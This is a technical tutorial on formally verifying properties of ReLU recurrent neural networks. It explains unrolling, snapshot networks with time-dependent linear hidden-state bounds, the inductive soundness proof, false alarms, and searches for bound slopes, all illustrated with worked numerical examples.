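# Proving properties of recurrent neural networks with time-dependent hidden-state bounds and k-induction

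## Recurrent networks, inductive proof and the unrolling method of 2019

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one input at a time and feeds stored values from each step into the next. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition, machine translation and other tasks in which earlier inputs affect how the network should treat the current one. A feed-forward network, by contrast, maps one input to one output and stores nothing between inputs.

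Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Several programs do this automatically for feed-forward networks. For a recurrent network, the proof has to cover every step of every allowed sequence, and the stored values at step 50 depend on all fifty inputs. One approach is to copy the network once per time step, which turns it into a large feed-forward network. Another is to guess a bound on the stored values, often one that grows with the time step, and prove that no single step can break it. Both approaches then use a feed-forward verifier to check the resulting problem.

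### The hidden state

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Let x^t be the input at time step t and v^t the list of values that the neurons of a layer take at that step. A ReLU recurrent layer computes

v^t = ReLU(W x^t + H v^(t−1) + b), with v^0 = 0.

The matrix W holds the weights on the current input, the square matrix H holds the weights on the previous step's values, and b is a list of constants. ReLU acts on each entry separately. The hidden state consists of the values that pass from one step to the next. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) describe the hidden state as a set of memory units, each storing one neuron's previous value. One neuron's memory unit can also affect the other neurons in its layer through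 H.

The smallest example has one neuron, with both weights equal to 1 and no constant, so v^t = ReLU(v^(t−1) + x^t), and the output is v^t. Starting from v^0 = 0, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Time step | Input | Memory unit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

At the fourth step the sum is −2, so ReLU outputs 0. At step t the memory unit holds v^(t−1), the neuron's value from the previous step. This delay matters when a bound on the memory unit depends on t.

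### Verification queries

Jacoby and colleagues write a query about an RNN as ⟨P, N, Q, T_max⟩, where P is a condition on the inputs, N is the network, Q is a condition on the outputs, and T_max is the longest sequence length covered. Q describes a violation of the desired property, so the property holds if nothing satisfies the query. For the one-neuron network, P could limit every input to between −3 and 3, Q could be an output of 16 or more, and T_max could be 5. Each step can raise the value by at most 3, so the output cannot exceed 15 within five steps. The query is therefore UNSAT (no such sequence exists), which proves that the output stays below 16 over those steps. If the threshold in Q were 15, the query would be SAT, with the sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 as the counterexample.

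A feed-forward verifier decides the same kind of question without the time bound. Given a network N and properties P and Q, it determines whether some input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q. For example, suppose N takes one number x and returns ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether x ≤ 5 guarantees an output below 20. P is then x ≤ 5, and Q is the violation, an output of at least 20. The input x = −10 satisfies P and gives an output of 20, so the guarantee fails.

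Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete verifiers, which reach a definite answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which reason about an enlarged set of possible outputs and so leave some true properties unproved. Complete verifiers can also run out of time, so in practice a query may end as SAT, UNSAT or unresolved.

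### The cost of a query

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it returns zero. Once every neuron's status is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. However, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that a naive search over a network with n ReLUs can produce 2^n separate subproblems. Their verifier considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary, and it proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

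They also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has one. The original proof proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input can be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed this gap by guessing the status of each ReLU instead. They also repaired the part of the proof showing that the problem is hard.

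That half encodes logical formulas as networks. The 3SAT problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) is 0 when all three alternatives fail and 1 otherwise, so a network can add up the satisfied clauses. The inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1, since the verifier could otherwise use a value such as 0.4. Bollig's version, in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), does this with extra neurons that compute ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. The 3SAT problem then becomes a verification query that requires these outputs to be zero and the count of satisfied clauses to equal the total number of clauses.

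Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. However, it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, and copying a network multiplies their number.

Many verifiers hand the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0. Tjeng and colleagues encode y = ReLU(z) exactly with one extra variable a, which is either 0 or 1:

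y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. When a = 0, the third constraint forces y = 0, so z cannot be positive. If the bounds show that z never changes sign, the neuron needs no such variable. An earlier encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti replaces both bounds with the larger of −l and u; *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) treats it as fundamentally the same, with slightly worse bounds.

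Sälzer and Lange point out that suitable bounds are guaranteed in general only if the input condition limits every input. The time per query also depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds for an image classifier without using the restricted input range, the mean time per query rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds. Loose bounds in one layer also loosen those in the layers after it, which is a problem for a network made of many copies in a row.

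### Inductive invariants

Researchers had to handle repeated steps in software verification, in the form of loops, long before they did in neural networks. The usual model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a rule for which states can follow which. An RNN fits this description because its state is the hidden state together with the time step, and each input moves it to a new state. Bollig describes an RNN as an automaton with infinitely many states, since hidden values are real numbers.

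To prove that a system never enters a set of bad states, one looks for a condition I with these properties:

- Start: I holds in the initial state.
- Step: if I holds in a state, it holds in every state that can follow.
- Exclusion: no bad state satisfies I.

The start and step conditions make I an inductive invariant. By induction, I then holds in every state the system can reach, however long it runs. Together with the exclusion condition, this proves that no reachable state is in the bad set, without having to list the reachable states.

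A condition can be true in every reachable state and still fail the step condition. For example, a system's state might be a single number s that starts at 1 and becomes 3s − 2 at each step. Since 3·1 − 2 = 1, s stays at 1. If the bad states are those with s > 2, the condition "s ≤ 2" is always true, but it is not inductive, because s = 2 satisfies it and the next state, s = 4, does not. The system never reaches s = 2, but the step condition must hold for every state with s ≤ 2, reachable or not.

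The stronger condition "s ≤ 1" works. It holds at the start, s ≤ 1 implies 3s − 2 ≤ 1, and it excludes every bad state. Strengthening a condition does not always work, though. The condition "s ≥ 1" passes the start and step checks but is useless here, because it allows s = 100.

A failed step check shows only that the condition is too weak to support its own proof; the condition may still be true. One can look for a different condition, or assume the condition at several consecutive earlier steps, as k-induction does. Finding a sufficient invariant automatically is undecidable in general, so no algorithm succeeds on every system. Jacoby and colleagues note that a common response is to search only among conditions of one fixed form, called a template.

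### Unrolling

The earliest general method for RNNs did not use invariants. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) studied agents whose actions come from a ReLU RNN, such as a controller that pushes a pendulum to keep it upright. They knew of no earlier formal verification method for such systems. Their method fixes a sequence length n and unrolls the RNN into a feed-forward network that takes all n inputs at once.

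For the one-neuron example and length five, the unrolled network has inputs x^1 to x^5 and computes v^1 = ReLU(x^1), v^2 = ReLU(v^1 + x^2), and so on up to v^5. Each copy receives the previous copy's value through an ordinary connection, so no memory unit is left. With several neurons, every copy uses the same W and H.

A layer in a standard feed-forward network receives values only from the previous layer, so the fifth input has to pass through the first four layers before the network uses it. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions for this. "Input on Start" multiplies every input by W in the first layer and carries the products forward. "Input on Demand" carries the raw inputs and applies W to each one when it is needed. The carrying nodes have to preserve negative numbers, which a single ReLU would set to zero. A pair of ReLUs preserves them because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), a substitution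 that Bollig uses for networks in general.

Both constructions are exact, meaning that the unrolled network and the RNN give the same output on every input sequence of length n. The proof shows that layer k of the unrolled network holds the RNN's hidden state at step k. A counterexample for the unrolled network is therefore also a counterexample for the RNN, and an UNSAT answer proves the property for the RNN on inputs of that length.

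The tool RNSVerify automates this. It takes a property with a step count in it, such as "after n steps the pendulum's angle is above −ε", and writes the agent, the environment and the negated property as one MILP for the commercial solver Gurobi. The agent acts at every step on everything it has observed so far, so a query about n steps contains an unrolling for each length up to n. In the pendulum test the RNN had 16 hidden units and received two numbers per step, the angle and the angular velocity. The number of variables in the MILP grew like this:

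| Steps | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Both counts follow a cubic polynomial exactly over all eight lengths that Akintunde and colleagues list. This is because an unrolling of length n has about n layers, each of which carries up to n waiting inputs, and the query adds up the unrollings of every length. Input on Demand is smaller because each waiting input takes up two numbers instead of sixteen.

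Without the environment, an unrolled RNN grows more slowly. Jacoby and colleagues count (t − 1)·n new nodes for t time steps and n memory units, leaving out any carrying nodes. The number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons is a bigger problem than size. With 16 hidden units, each further step adds 16 ReLUs and multiplies the number of patterns by 65,536. If the bounds are good, a solver will rule out most of these patterns early, but this is not guaranteed.

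The measured times are less regular than the sizes. For ε = π/10, Input on Start took 0.056 seconds at one step and 693.2 seconds at eight, while Input on Demand took 31.93 seconds at seven steps but only 0.689 at eight. Such drops probably occur because a search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to rule out every branch. With ε = π/70 and three steps, the tool returned a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the controller pushes it the same way each time until it passes the limit. The proofs apply to the piecewise-linear approximation of the pendulum's physics used in the MILP, not necessarily to the exact physics.

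The longest run Akintunde and colleagues report has eight steps, although they concluded that their tool "scales well with the number of steps". Jacoby and colleagues objected, before timing the tool against their own, that a sequence in real applications of RNNs can contain hundreds of inputs. A proof for eight steps also does not cover the ninth, which needs a new and larger query however fast the solver is. An exact method cannot drop the length limit altogether, because Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence of any length brings the output to one half.

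The copies in an unrolled network share W, H and b, and differ only in the hidden state that enters them. If a single condition described every hidden state that could enter, a verifier might be able to check one copy once and have the result hold for all of them.

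## The 2020 method: hidden-state bounds that grow with time

The one-neuron network from the previous section adds each input to its stored value, so no fixed limit on that value can be inductive. Suppose the inputs lie between −3 and 3 and the candidate upper limit is some positive number c. If the memory unit holds exactly c, an input of 3 raises it to c + 3, so the step check fails for every c. A limit that rises by 3 at each step allows for the new input. Jacoby and colleagues use limits of this kind in the method they presented at the verification conference ATVA in October 2020. They express these limits by making the time step an input of the network that the verifier examines.

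### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues build what they call a snapshot network from the RNN by turning each memory unit into an ordinary input, with the same connections and weights, and adding an input t for the time step. The snapshot network has no memory, so it is a feed-forward network. It computes a single step of the RNN from whatever hidden state it is given as input.

For the one-neuron RNN, the snapshot network has three inputs: the current input x, the memory value m and the time t. It computes

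v = ReLU(m + x),

and v is also the output. The time input has no connection to any neuron and exists only so that constraints can refer to it. Setting x = −1, m = 2 and t = 3 gives v = 1, which is what the RNN computed at the third step of the earlier example.

The verifier could also set m = 2 and t = 1, although the RNN's memory unit always holds 0 at the first step. The snapshot network still computes an output for this impossible state, so the proof needs a constraint that links m to t. The candidate bound provides this constraint.

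The new inputs replace the memory units one for one, so the network grows by one neuron and the number of ReLUs stays the same. In an RNN with several hidden layers, the memory inputs of a later layer connect directly to that layer and skip the ones before it. Jacoby and colleagues acknowledge that this departs slightly from the standard definition of a feed-forward network.

### The linear template

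Each memory unit gets a lower and an upper bound of the form

α_l·(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u·(t − 1),

where the slopes α_l and α_u are numbers still to be found. The next section covers the search for them. For now, suppose that someone has supplied them, perhaps an engineer who knows the system. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so α_l = 0 always works for a ReLU neuron.

The template uses t − 1 because the value in the memory unit at step t depends only on the t − 1 earlier inputs. At t = 1 there are no earlier inputs, so the memory unit holds 0. Both bounds are also 0, so the start condition holds for any slopes.

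This one-step difference can decide whether a proof exists. In the query from the previous section, inputs lie between −3 and 3, T_max = 5, and an output of 16 or more is forbidden. The upper bound on the memory unit m must rise by at least 3 per step to allow for the largest input, so α_u must be at least 3. With the bound m ≤ α_u·(t − 1), the output at step 5 is at most 4α_u + 3, so any slope that is at least 3 but less than 3.25 proves the property. With the bound m ≤ α_u·t, even the smallest possible slope, 3, allows m to be 15 and the output to be 18 at step 5, so no slope works. The pseudocode in the 2020 paper uses this looser bound, while the definitions and the worked example use t − 1.

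Jacoby and colleagues chose bounds linear in t partly because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints. They note that these tools typically do not support bounds quadratic in t. Using only linear bounds rules out some proofs, since hidden values can grow in ways that a linear bound fits poorly.

### The invariant check and the property check

The basic method assumes that the conditions on inputs and outputs are the same at every step. The input condition P is that a constraint ψ₁ holds at every step up to T_max, and the violation Q is that a constraint ψ₂ holds at one or more of those steps. In the running example, ψ₁ is −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 and ψ₂ is "the output is at least 16". Neither constraint refers to a particular step, so both can apply to the snapshot network unchanged.

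Write I(m, t) for the statement that the memory values m lie within the candidate bounds at time t. After checking that I(0, 1) holds, the method sends two queries about the snapshot network to the verifier:

- Invariant check: are there values with ψ₁, t ≥ 1 and I(m, t) for which I(v, t + 1) is false?
- Property check: are there values with ψ₁, 1 ≤ t ≤ T_max and I(m, t) for which the output satisfies ψ₂?

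The invariant check puts v where m used to be because the value a neuron computes at step t is what its memory unit holds at step t + 1. With slopes of 0 and 3, the two queries for the running example are:

| | Invariant check | Property check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 |
| Time | t ≥ 1 | 1 ≤ t ≤ 5 |
| Memory value | 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t − 1) | 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t − 1) |
| Violation | v > 3t | v ≥ 16 |
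| Answer | UNSAT | UNSAT |

The bound on the memory unit at step t + 1 is 3((t + 1) − 1) = 3t, so a violation of the invariant means v > 3t. (The lower bound cannot fail, since v is the output of a ReLU.) From m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3 it follows that

m + x ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.

Since 3t is positive, v ≤ 3t still holds after applying ReLU, so the invariant check passes. The property check also passes, because v ≤ 3t and t ≤ 5 give v ≤ 15. This is the true maximum of v, so the bound loses no precision in this example.

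As printed in the 2020 paper, the invariant check for this example has only the upper bound on m and no condition on t. A verifier could then find t = −1, m = −6 and x = 0, which gives v = 0. This exceeds the next step's bound of 3·(−1) = −3, so the query would be SAT even though the invariant is correct. Adding either t ≥ 1 or m ≥ 0 fixes this. The lower bound on m works because 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t − 1) is impossible when t is less than 1.

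The violation v > 3t must also be a strict inequality. If a verifier accepts only "greater than or equal to", the query v ≥ 3t is SAT, since m = 3(t − 1) and x = 3 give exactly 3t. A slope of 3.1 avoids this by leaving a margin of 0.1 at each step. The output at step 5 is then at most 15.4, still below 16.

When a layer has several memory units, each neuron's new value can depend on all of them, so I(m, t) includes the bounds on every unit. The verifier assumes all these bounds hold at step t and checks whether any of them can fail at step t + 1.

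Without the invariant check, the method could prove false properties. For example, the bound m ≤ t − 1 is wrong for this network, because the inputs 2, −1 and 3 leave 4 in the memory unit at the fourth step, where the bound allows only 3. With this bound, the property check would prove that the output never exceeds 4 + 3 = 7 within five steps, although it can reach 15. The invariant check rejects the bound because t = 1, m = 0 and x = 3 give v = 3, while the bound for step 2 is 1. With this check, a bad guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, so the bounds can come from any source.

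### Why two UNSAT answers prove the property

Jacoby and colleagues justify the method with a lemma. In the notation used here, if I(0, 1) holds and both the invariant check and the property check are UNSAT, then the original query ⟨P, N, Q, T_max⟩ about the RNN is also UNSAT. They omit the proof, which they describe as a straightforward induction.

For the proof, take any run of the RNN whose inputs x^1, x^2, … all satisfy ψ₁. Let m^t be the contents of the memory units at step t, so that m^1 = 0 and m^(t+1) = v^t. The first part of the proof shows by induction that I(m^t, t) holds at every step t.

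- Start: at t = 1 the memory units hold 0, and I(0, 1) holds by assumption.
- Step: suppose I(m^t, t) holds. Give the snapshot network the inputs x^t, m^t and t. It has the same weights as the RNN, so its neurons take exactly the values v^t that the RNN computes at step t. These inputs meet all the assumptions of the invariant check. Since that check is UNSAT, I(v^t, t + 1) cannot be false. But v^t is m^(t+1), so I(m^(t+1), t + 1) holds.

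The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the original query were SAT. Then there would be a run with allowed inputs and a step s ≤ T_max at which the output satisfies ψ₂. The induction shows that I(m^s, s) holds. Giving x^s, m^s and s to the snapshot network would then satisfy every assumption of the property check and produce the same forbidden output. The property check would be SAT, which contradicts the assumption that it is UNSAT. ∎

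The argument relies only on the snapshot network and the RNN computing the same values for one step, so the lemma holds for any activation function that the verifier can handle correctly, not just ReLU. The lemma does not protect against programming errors. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports counterexamples to properties that RnnVerify, the tool built by Jacoby and colleagues, had reported as proved.

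### False alarms

The lemma cannot be used to show that a property fails. If the property check is SAT, the verifier has found a memory value inside the bounds that leads to a forbidden output, but the RNN may be unable to reach that value. The check is an over-approximation, meaning it covers every state the RNN can reach and usually many that it cannot.

A slope of 4 in the running example shows how this happens. The bound m ≤ 4(t − 1) passes the invariant check because 4(t − 1) + 3 is less than 4t. But the property check is SAT with t = 5, m = 16 and x = 0, which gives an output of 16. This is a false alarm, because the real memory unit holds at most 12 at step 5. A slope of 3 removes it.

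Tighter slopes do not always help when there are several memory units, because the template bounds each one separately. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), again with inputs between −3 and 3. At most one of them can be positive at a time, so the sum of their memory values never exceeds 3. The smallest slope that passes the invariant check is 3 for each neuron, so at step 2 the bounds allow both memory values to be 3, for a sum of 6. A true property that depends on the sum can therefore fail the property check even when both slopes are as small as possible.

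In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) faced the same ambiguity with networks trained by trial and error to control systems such as internet traffic. They searched for violations from arbitrary states and treated a counterexample as inconclusive if it did not begin in an initial state.

Checking whether an alarm is real requires a full input sequence, but the verifier returns only one input and the memory values before it. An exact query about the unrolled network can determine whether the alarm is real, but it requires the computation that the snapshot network was meant to avoid. The exception is a violation at t = 1, where both bounds are 0. The verifier must then have used the RNN's true starting state, so the single input it found is a real counterexample.

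### What the length limit applies to

The invariant check in the running example has no upper limit on t, so its UNSAT answer proves that the memory unit is at most 3(t − 1) at every step. The property check proves a bound on the output for only the first five steps. This limit is necessary because six inputs of 3 produce an output of 18, which violates the property.

Extending the property check to 500 steps means changing t ≤ 5 to t ≤ 500 and raising the forbidden output to, say, 1,501. The snapshot network stays the same, whereas unrolling would need 500 copies of the neuron. Jacoby and colleagues therefore describe the complexity of their procedure as independent of the number of steps. That holds for the size of the two queries, but the solving time can still vary. With 500 steps, the sum m + x ranges from −3 to 1,500 instead of −3 to 15, and wider ranges can slow a verifier down, as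 Tjeng and colleagues found for image classifiers.

A longer limit also makes the property harder to prove. If the upper bound on the hidden state has a positive slope, it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold on the output. A query with a large T_max can take as little computation as one with a small T_max and still return an inconclusive SAT answer.

Some properties can be proved without an upper limit on t. Suppose the forbidden output in the running example is 3t + 1 or more. The inequality v ≤ 3t rules this out at every step, so a property check that constrains t only by t ≥ 1 would be UNSAT, and the proof would cover sequences of every length. A verifier based on MILP may still need an upper limit on t, because the standard encoding of a ReLU requires finite bounds on its input.

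### Treating time as a real number

Time steps are whole numbers, but Jacoby and colleagues let t take any real value in its range, because feed-forward networks usually have continuous inputs. The verifier's search may therefore include a state at "step 2.5". This cannot produce a false proof, because the real numbers from 1 to T_max include all the whole ones, so the change can only add satisfying assignments.

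Allowing non-integer values of t can cause false alarms even when the bounds are exact. For example, an RNN that ignores its input and counts steps computes v^t = ReLU(v^(t−1) + 1), so its outputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The property that no output lies between 2.25 and 2.75 is therefore true. With both slopes equal to 1, the template gives m = t − 1, which is exactly what the memory unit holds, and the invariant check is UNSAT. But the property check is SAT with t = 2.5 and m = 1.5, since v is then 2.5. Adjusting the slopes cannot help because the bounds are already exact.

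Fractional values of t don't affect the running example, because its worst case is at t = 5, a whole number. For networks where they do, a MILP solver can require t to be an integer. Another option is to check the property separately for each t from 1 to T_max. The number of queries then grows with the sequence length, but each query still involves a network the size of a single copy.

### Conditions that mention time

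Some properties apply only at certain steps, or have limits that change over the sequence. Because t is an input of the snapshot network, Jacoby and colleagues can handle several kinds of conditions on t.

An input range that is linear in t, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t, carries over to the snapshot network unchanged. The forbidden output can also depend linearly on t, as in the example with 3t + 1.

**A single step.** To prove that the output is at most 10 at step 5, one fixes t = 5 in the property check and looks for an output above 10. The invariant check does not change, because the bounds must still hold at every step leading up to step 5.

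Piecewise-linear conditions may require extra neurons. Jacoby and colleagues give the example max(x₁, x₂) ≥ 5t, where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs at the same step. One extra ReLU is enough for this condition, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

A condition that is not piecewise linear needs a piecewise-linear approximation that allows every input the original allows. Suppose the input x at step t is at most t², with t between 1 and 5. The line 6t − 5 equals t² at both ends of this range and lies above it in between, so x ≤ 6t − 5 can replace the original condition. A proof under this weaker condition also holds under the original.

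The snapshot network contains only the current input, so it cannot directly express a condition that compares inputs at different steps, such as a requirement that the input change by at most 0.1 from one step to the next. Leaving the condition out is safe because the proof then covers every sequence that meets it, along with others that don't. However, those extra sequences may include some that violate the property, in which case the proof fails. The alternative is to add memory units that store the previous input.

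Being able to state a condition does not guarantee a good bound. If the one-neuron network receives inputs with 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t, an upper bound with slope α_u passes the invariant check only if

α_u·(t − 1) + 5t ≤ α_u·t,

which simplifies to α_u ≥ 5t. No slope satisfies this for every t, so here the invariant check also needs the limit t ≤ T_max, and the slope has to be at least 5·T_max. For T_max = 50 it is 250. At step 50 the resulting bound on the memory unit is 12,250, twice the true maximum of 6,125. At step 2 it is 250, although the memory unit can hold at most 5.

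## Finding the bounds and repairing them when a check fails

The soundness argument for the snapshot network works with slopes from any source, so the remaining task is to find slopes that pass both checks. Jacoby and colleagues search for them automatically, using the result of each check to adjust the candidate. For an upper bound, if the invariant check is SAT, they treat the bound as too tight and raise the slope. If the invariant check is UNSAT but the property check is SAT, the bound is valid but too loose, so they lower the slope.

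### Binary search for one memory unit

With a single memory unit, these two rules lead to a binary search. The algorithm keeps a range of possible slopes, initially from −M to M for some large number M, and tries the midpoint. If the midpoint fails the invariant check, it becomes the new lower end of the range, and if it passes that check but fails the property check, it becomes the new upper end. The search succeeds when a slope passes both checks and returns False when the range becomes narrower than a small constant ε.

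With M = 100, the search for the running example (no output of 16 or more within five steps) goes as follows:

| Slope tried | Invariant check | Property check | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAT | not run | 0 to 100 |
| 50 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 12.5 |
| 6.25 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 6.25 |
| 3.125 | UNSAT | UNSAT | proved |

This takes eleven queries. Only slopes of at least 3 and below 3.25 work. Until the search finds one, the lower end of the range stays below 3 and the upper end stays at 3.25 or above, so the range stays wider than 0.25. Any ε up to 0.25 is therefore small enough, but a larger ε could end the search before it finds a slope that works.

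Jacoby and colleagues give two reasons why the search might return False. The property may be false, or its proof may need a more complicated invariant than a linear one. The search might also return False because it moved away from a suitable slope.

### When weakening a bound makes the check harder

The slope α appears twice in the invariant check, since the verifier assumes m ≤ α(t − 1) and searches for a new value above αt. Raising α relaxes the limit on the new value but also allows larger previous memory values. If the memory unit feeds back into its neuron with weight w, raising α by 1 raises the limit by t and the largest possible sum by w(t − 1). The limit always rises faster when w ≤ 1, but when w > 1 the sum rises faster once t is large enough, and weakening the bound then makes the check harder to pass.

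The following example, which is not in the 2020 paper, has w = 2:

v = ReLU(2m + x), with x between −2 and −1.

The memory unit starts at 0 and every input is negative, so m stays at 0 forever. The bound with slope 0 passes the invariant check, since m = 0 gives a sum of at most −1. For a positive slope, the worst case is m = α(t − 1) and x = −1, so the check passes only if

2α(t − 1) − 1 ≤ αt, which simplifies to α(t − 2) ≤ 1.

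This means α ≤ 1/3 if the check covers t ≤ 5, and only slope 0 passes if it covers every t. A loose bound is therefore true of this network but not inductive, and loosening it further does not help. A binary search over slopes from 0 to 100 would start at 50, where the check fails, then try 75, 87.5 and so on until it returned False.

The algorithm as Jacoby and colleagues wrote it avoids this because it first tries the midpoint of −M and M, which is 0, the correct slope. A short calculation shows that starting at 0 works for any single ReLU unit whose input range does not change with time and whose lower slope is 0. Let c be the largest value that the input and the constant can contribute to the sum. If c ≤ 0, slope 0 passes the invariant check, and no tighter upper bound exists. If c > 0 and w is positive, the check requires α·(t − w(t − 1)) ≥ c at every step. A slope can satisfy this only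 if t − w(t − 1) is positive at every step, and then every larger slope passes too. If c > 0 and w is zero or negative, the worst case is m = 0, and larger slopes again pass. Weakening the bound after a failed check is therefore safe for one such unit if the search begins at 0, but not if it begins at a loose bound or covers several units at once.

Amir and colleagues used the same rule and a binary search for feed-forward controllers, reasoning that many of the properties they studied are monotonic, meaning they become easier to prove as the allowed inputs shrink. In their study of Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends internet traffic, they fixed the inputs to excellent network conditions and searched for the largest rate decrease the controller could output. The number they varied appeared only in the condition on the output, so moving it in one direction could only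 make the query easier to satisfy. The invariant check for an RNN has no such guarantee, because the slope appears in both the assumption and the conclusion.

### Searching layer by layer

For an RNN with several hidden layers and one memory unit in each, Jacoby and colleagues bound the layers in order and use the bounds already proved for earlier layers when checking later ones. Their algorithm has these steps:

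1. Give every layer's bound the very large slope M, and return False if any of these bounds fails its invariant check.
2. Run the property check with all the current bounds, and stop if it is UNSAT.
3. Otherwise, go through the layers and try the midpoint of each one's remaining range. If the tighter bound passes the invariant check, keep it. If not, keep the old bound and raise the lower end of the range.
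4. Return to step 2, or return False if every range is already narrower than ε.

This algorithm always has a valid set of bounds after step 1, so it can run the property check at any time. Its weakness is step 1, which is commented "Loose invariant, should hold" in the pseudocode but does not hold for the network ReLU(2m + x) above. With M = 100, t = 3, m = 200 and x = −1, the new value is 399, above the limit of 300. The algorithm immediately returns False, although slope 0 would have worked.

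A two-layer example from the same paper shows another difficulty. The first neuron computes ReLU(m₁ + x), with x between −3 and 3, and the second adds the first neuron's new value to its own memory m₂. The property is that the output, taken here to be the second neuron's value, stays below 60 for five steps. The proposed bounds are m₁ ≤ 3(t − 1) and m₂ ≤ 9(t − 1). Jacoby and colleagues justify the slope of 9 by noting that the first neuron's largest possible values add up to 3 + 6 + … + 3t, which is at most 9t for t ≤ 5.

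That argument proves the bound by summing over all earlier steps, but the invariant check uses only a single step, and the bound fails it. At t = 4 the bounds allow m₁ = 9 and m₂ = 27. With x = 3 the new values are 12 and 39, and the limit on the second is 36. The check needs a slope of at least 3t for the second neuron, because the first neuron can add up to 3t at step t. To carry the bound to step 5, the check must cover t ≤ 4, so the slope must be at least 12. The property check at step 5 then allows an output of 4·12 + 15 = 63, which is a false alarm because the true maximum is 45. No pair of slopes of this form proves the property.

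### Two units in one layer

When one layer has several memory units, their slopes depend on one another. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a two-unit layer. Writing a and b for the memory values and a′ and b′ for the new ones, the layer computes

a′ = ReLU(a + b − x) and b′ = ReLU(b − a + 2x),

with x between −3 and 3. The output is a′ + b′, which must stay below 90 for three steps. Both lower slopes are 0.

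The upper bounds on a and b start with slopes of 5 and 0. The bound on a passes the check because 5(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 5t. The bound on b fails because x = 3 gives b′ = 6 at the first step. Raising b's slope to 2 does not yet fix this, and it breaks the bound on a, because at t = 3 the new value of a can reach 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, above the limit of 15. Whether a's bound survives the change depends on how much room it had. With a slope of 8 for a, the new value could reach only 16 + 4 + 3 = 23, within the limit of 24, but raising b's slope to 3 would bring it to 25 and break that bound too.

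The smallest slopes that work can be calculated directly. Since a is never negative, b can rise by at most 6 per step, and it does so when a = 0 and x = 3. The slope for b must therefore be at least 6. The worst case for a is when both memory values are at their limits and x = −3. If α is the slope for a, the check requires

α(t − 1) + 6(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt, which simplifies to α ≥ 6t − 3.

The smallest slope that works is 15 for t ≤ 3 and 117 for t ≤ 20, and no slope works for every t. Jacoby and colleagues get a = 21 and b = 6, which agrees with this formula at t = 4 because their induction step goes one step past t = 3.

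Starting from loose bounds helps even less with two units than with one. If both units get the same slope M, the bound on a requires 2M(t − 1) + 3 ≤ Mt, which is false at t = 2 for every M. A search that starts with equal slopes and raises them together will therefore never succeed, even though slopes of 15 and 6 pass the check.

### Solving for all the slopes at once

Jacoby and colleagues find an initial set of slopes by writing the invariant condition for a whole layer as a MILP with the slopes as unknowns. The condition has to hold for every allowed memory value and input. For separate bounds, this reduces to checking the worst case, in which each memory value is at its upper limit if its weight is positive and at its lower limit if its weight is negative.

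For the two-unit layer, with α for a's slope and β for b's, the constraints for three time steps are:

| Time step | From the limit on a | From the limit on b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α ≥ 3 | β ≥ 6 |
| 2 | α ≥ β + 3 | β ≥ 6 |
| 3 | α ≥ 2β + 3 | β ≥ 6 |

Many pairs of slopes satisfy these inequalities, so the MILP also has a cost function. Jacoby and colleagues minimise the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes, which favours tight bounds on both sides. Here that gives α = 15 and β = 6.

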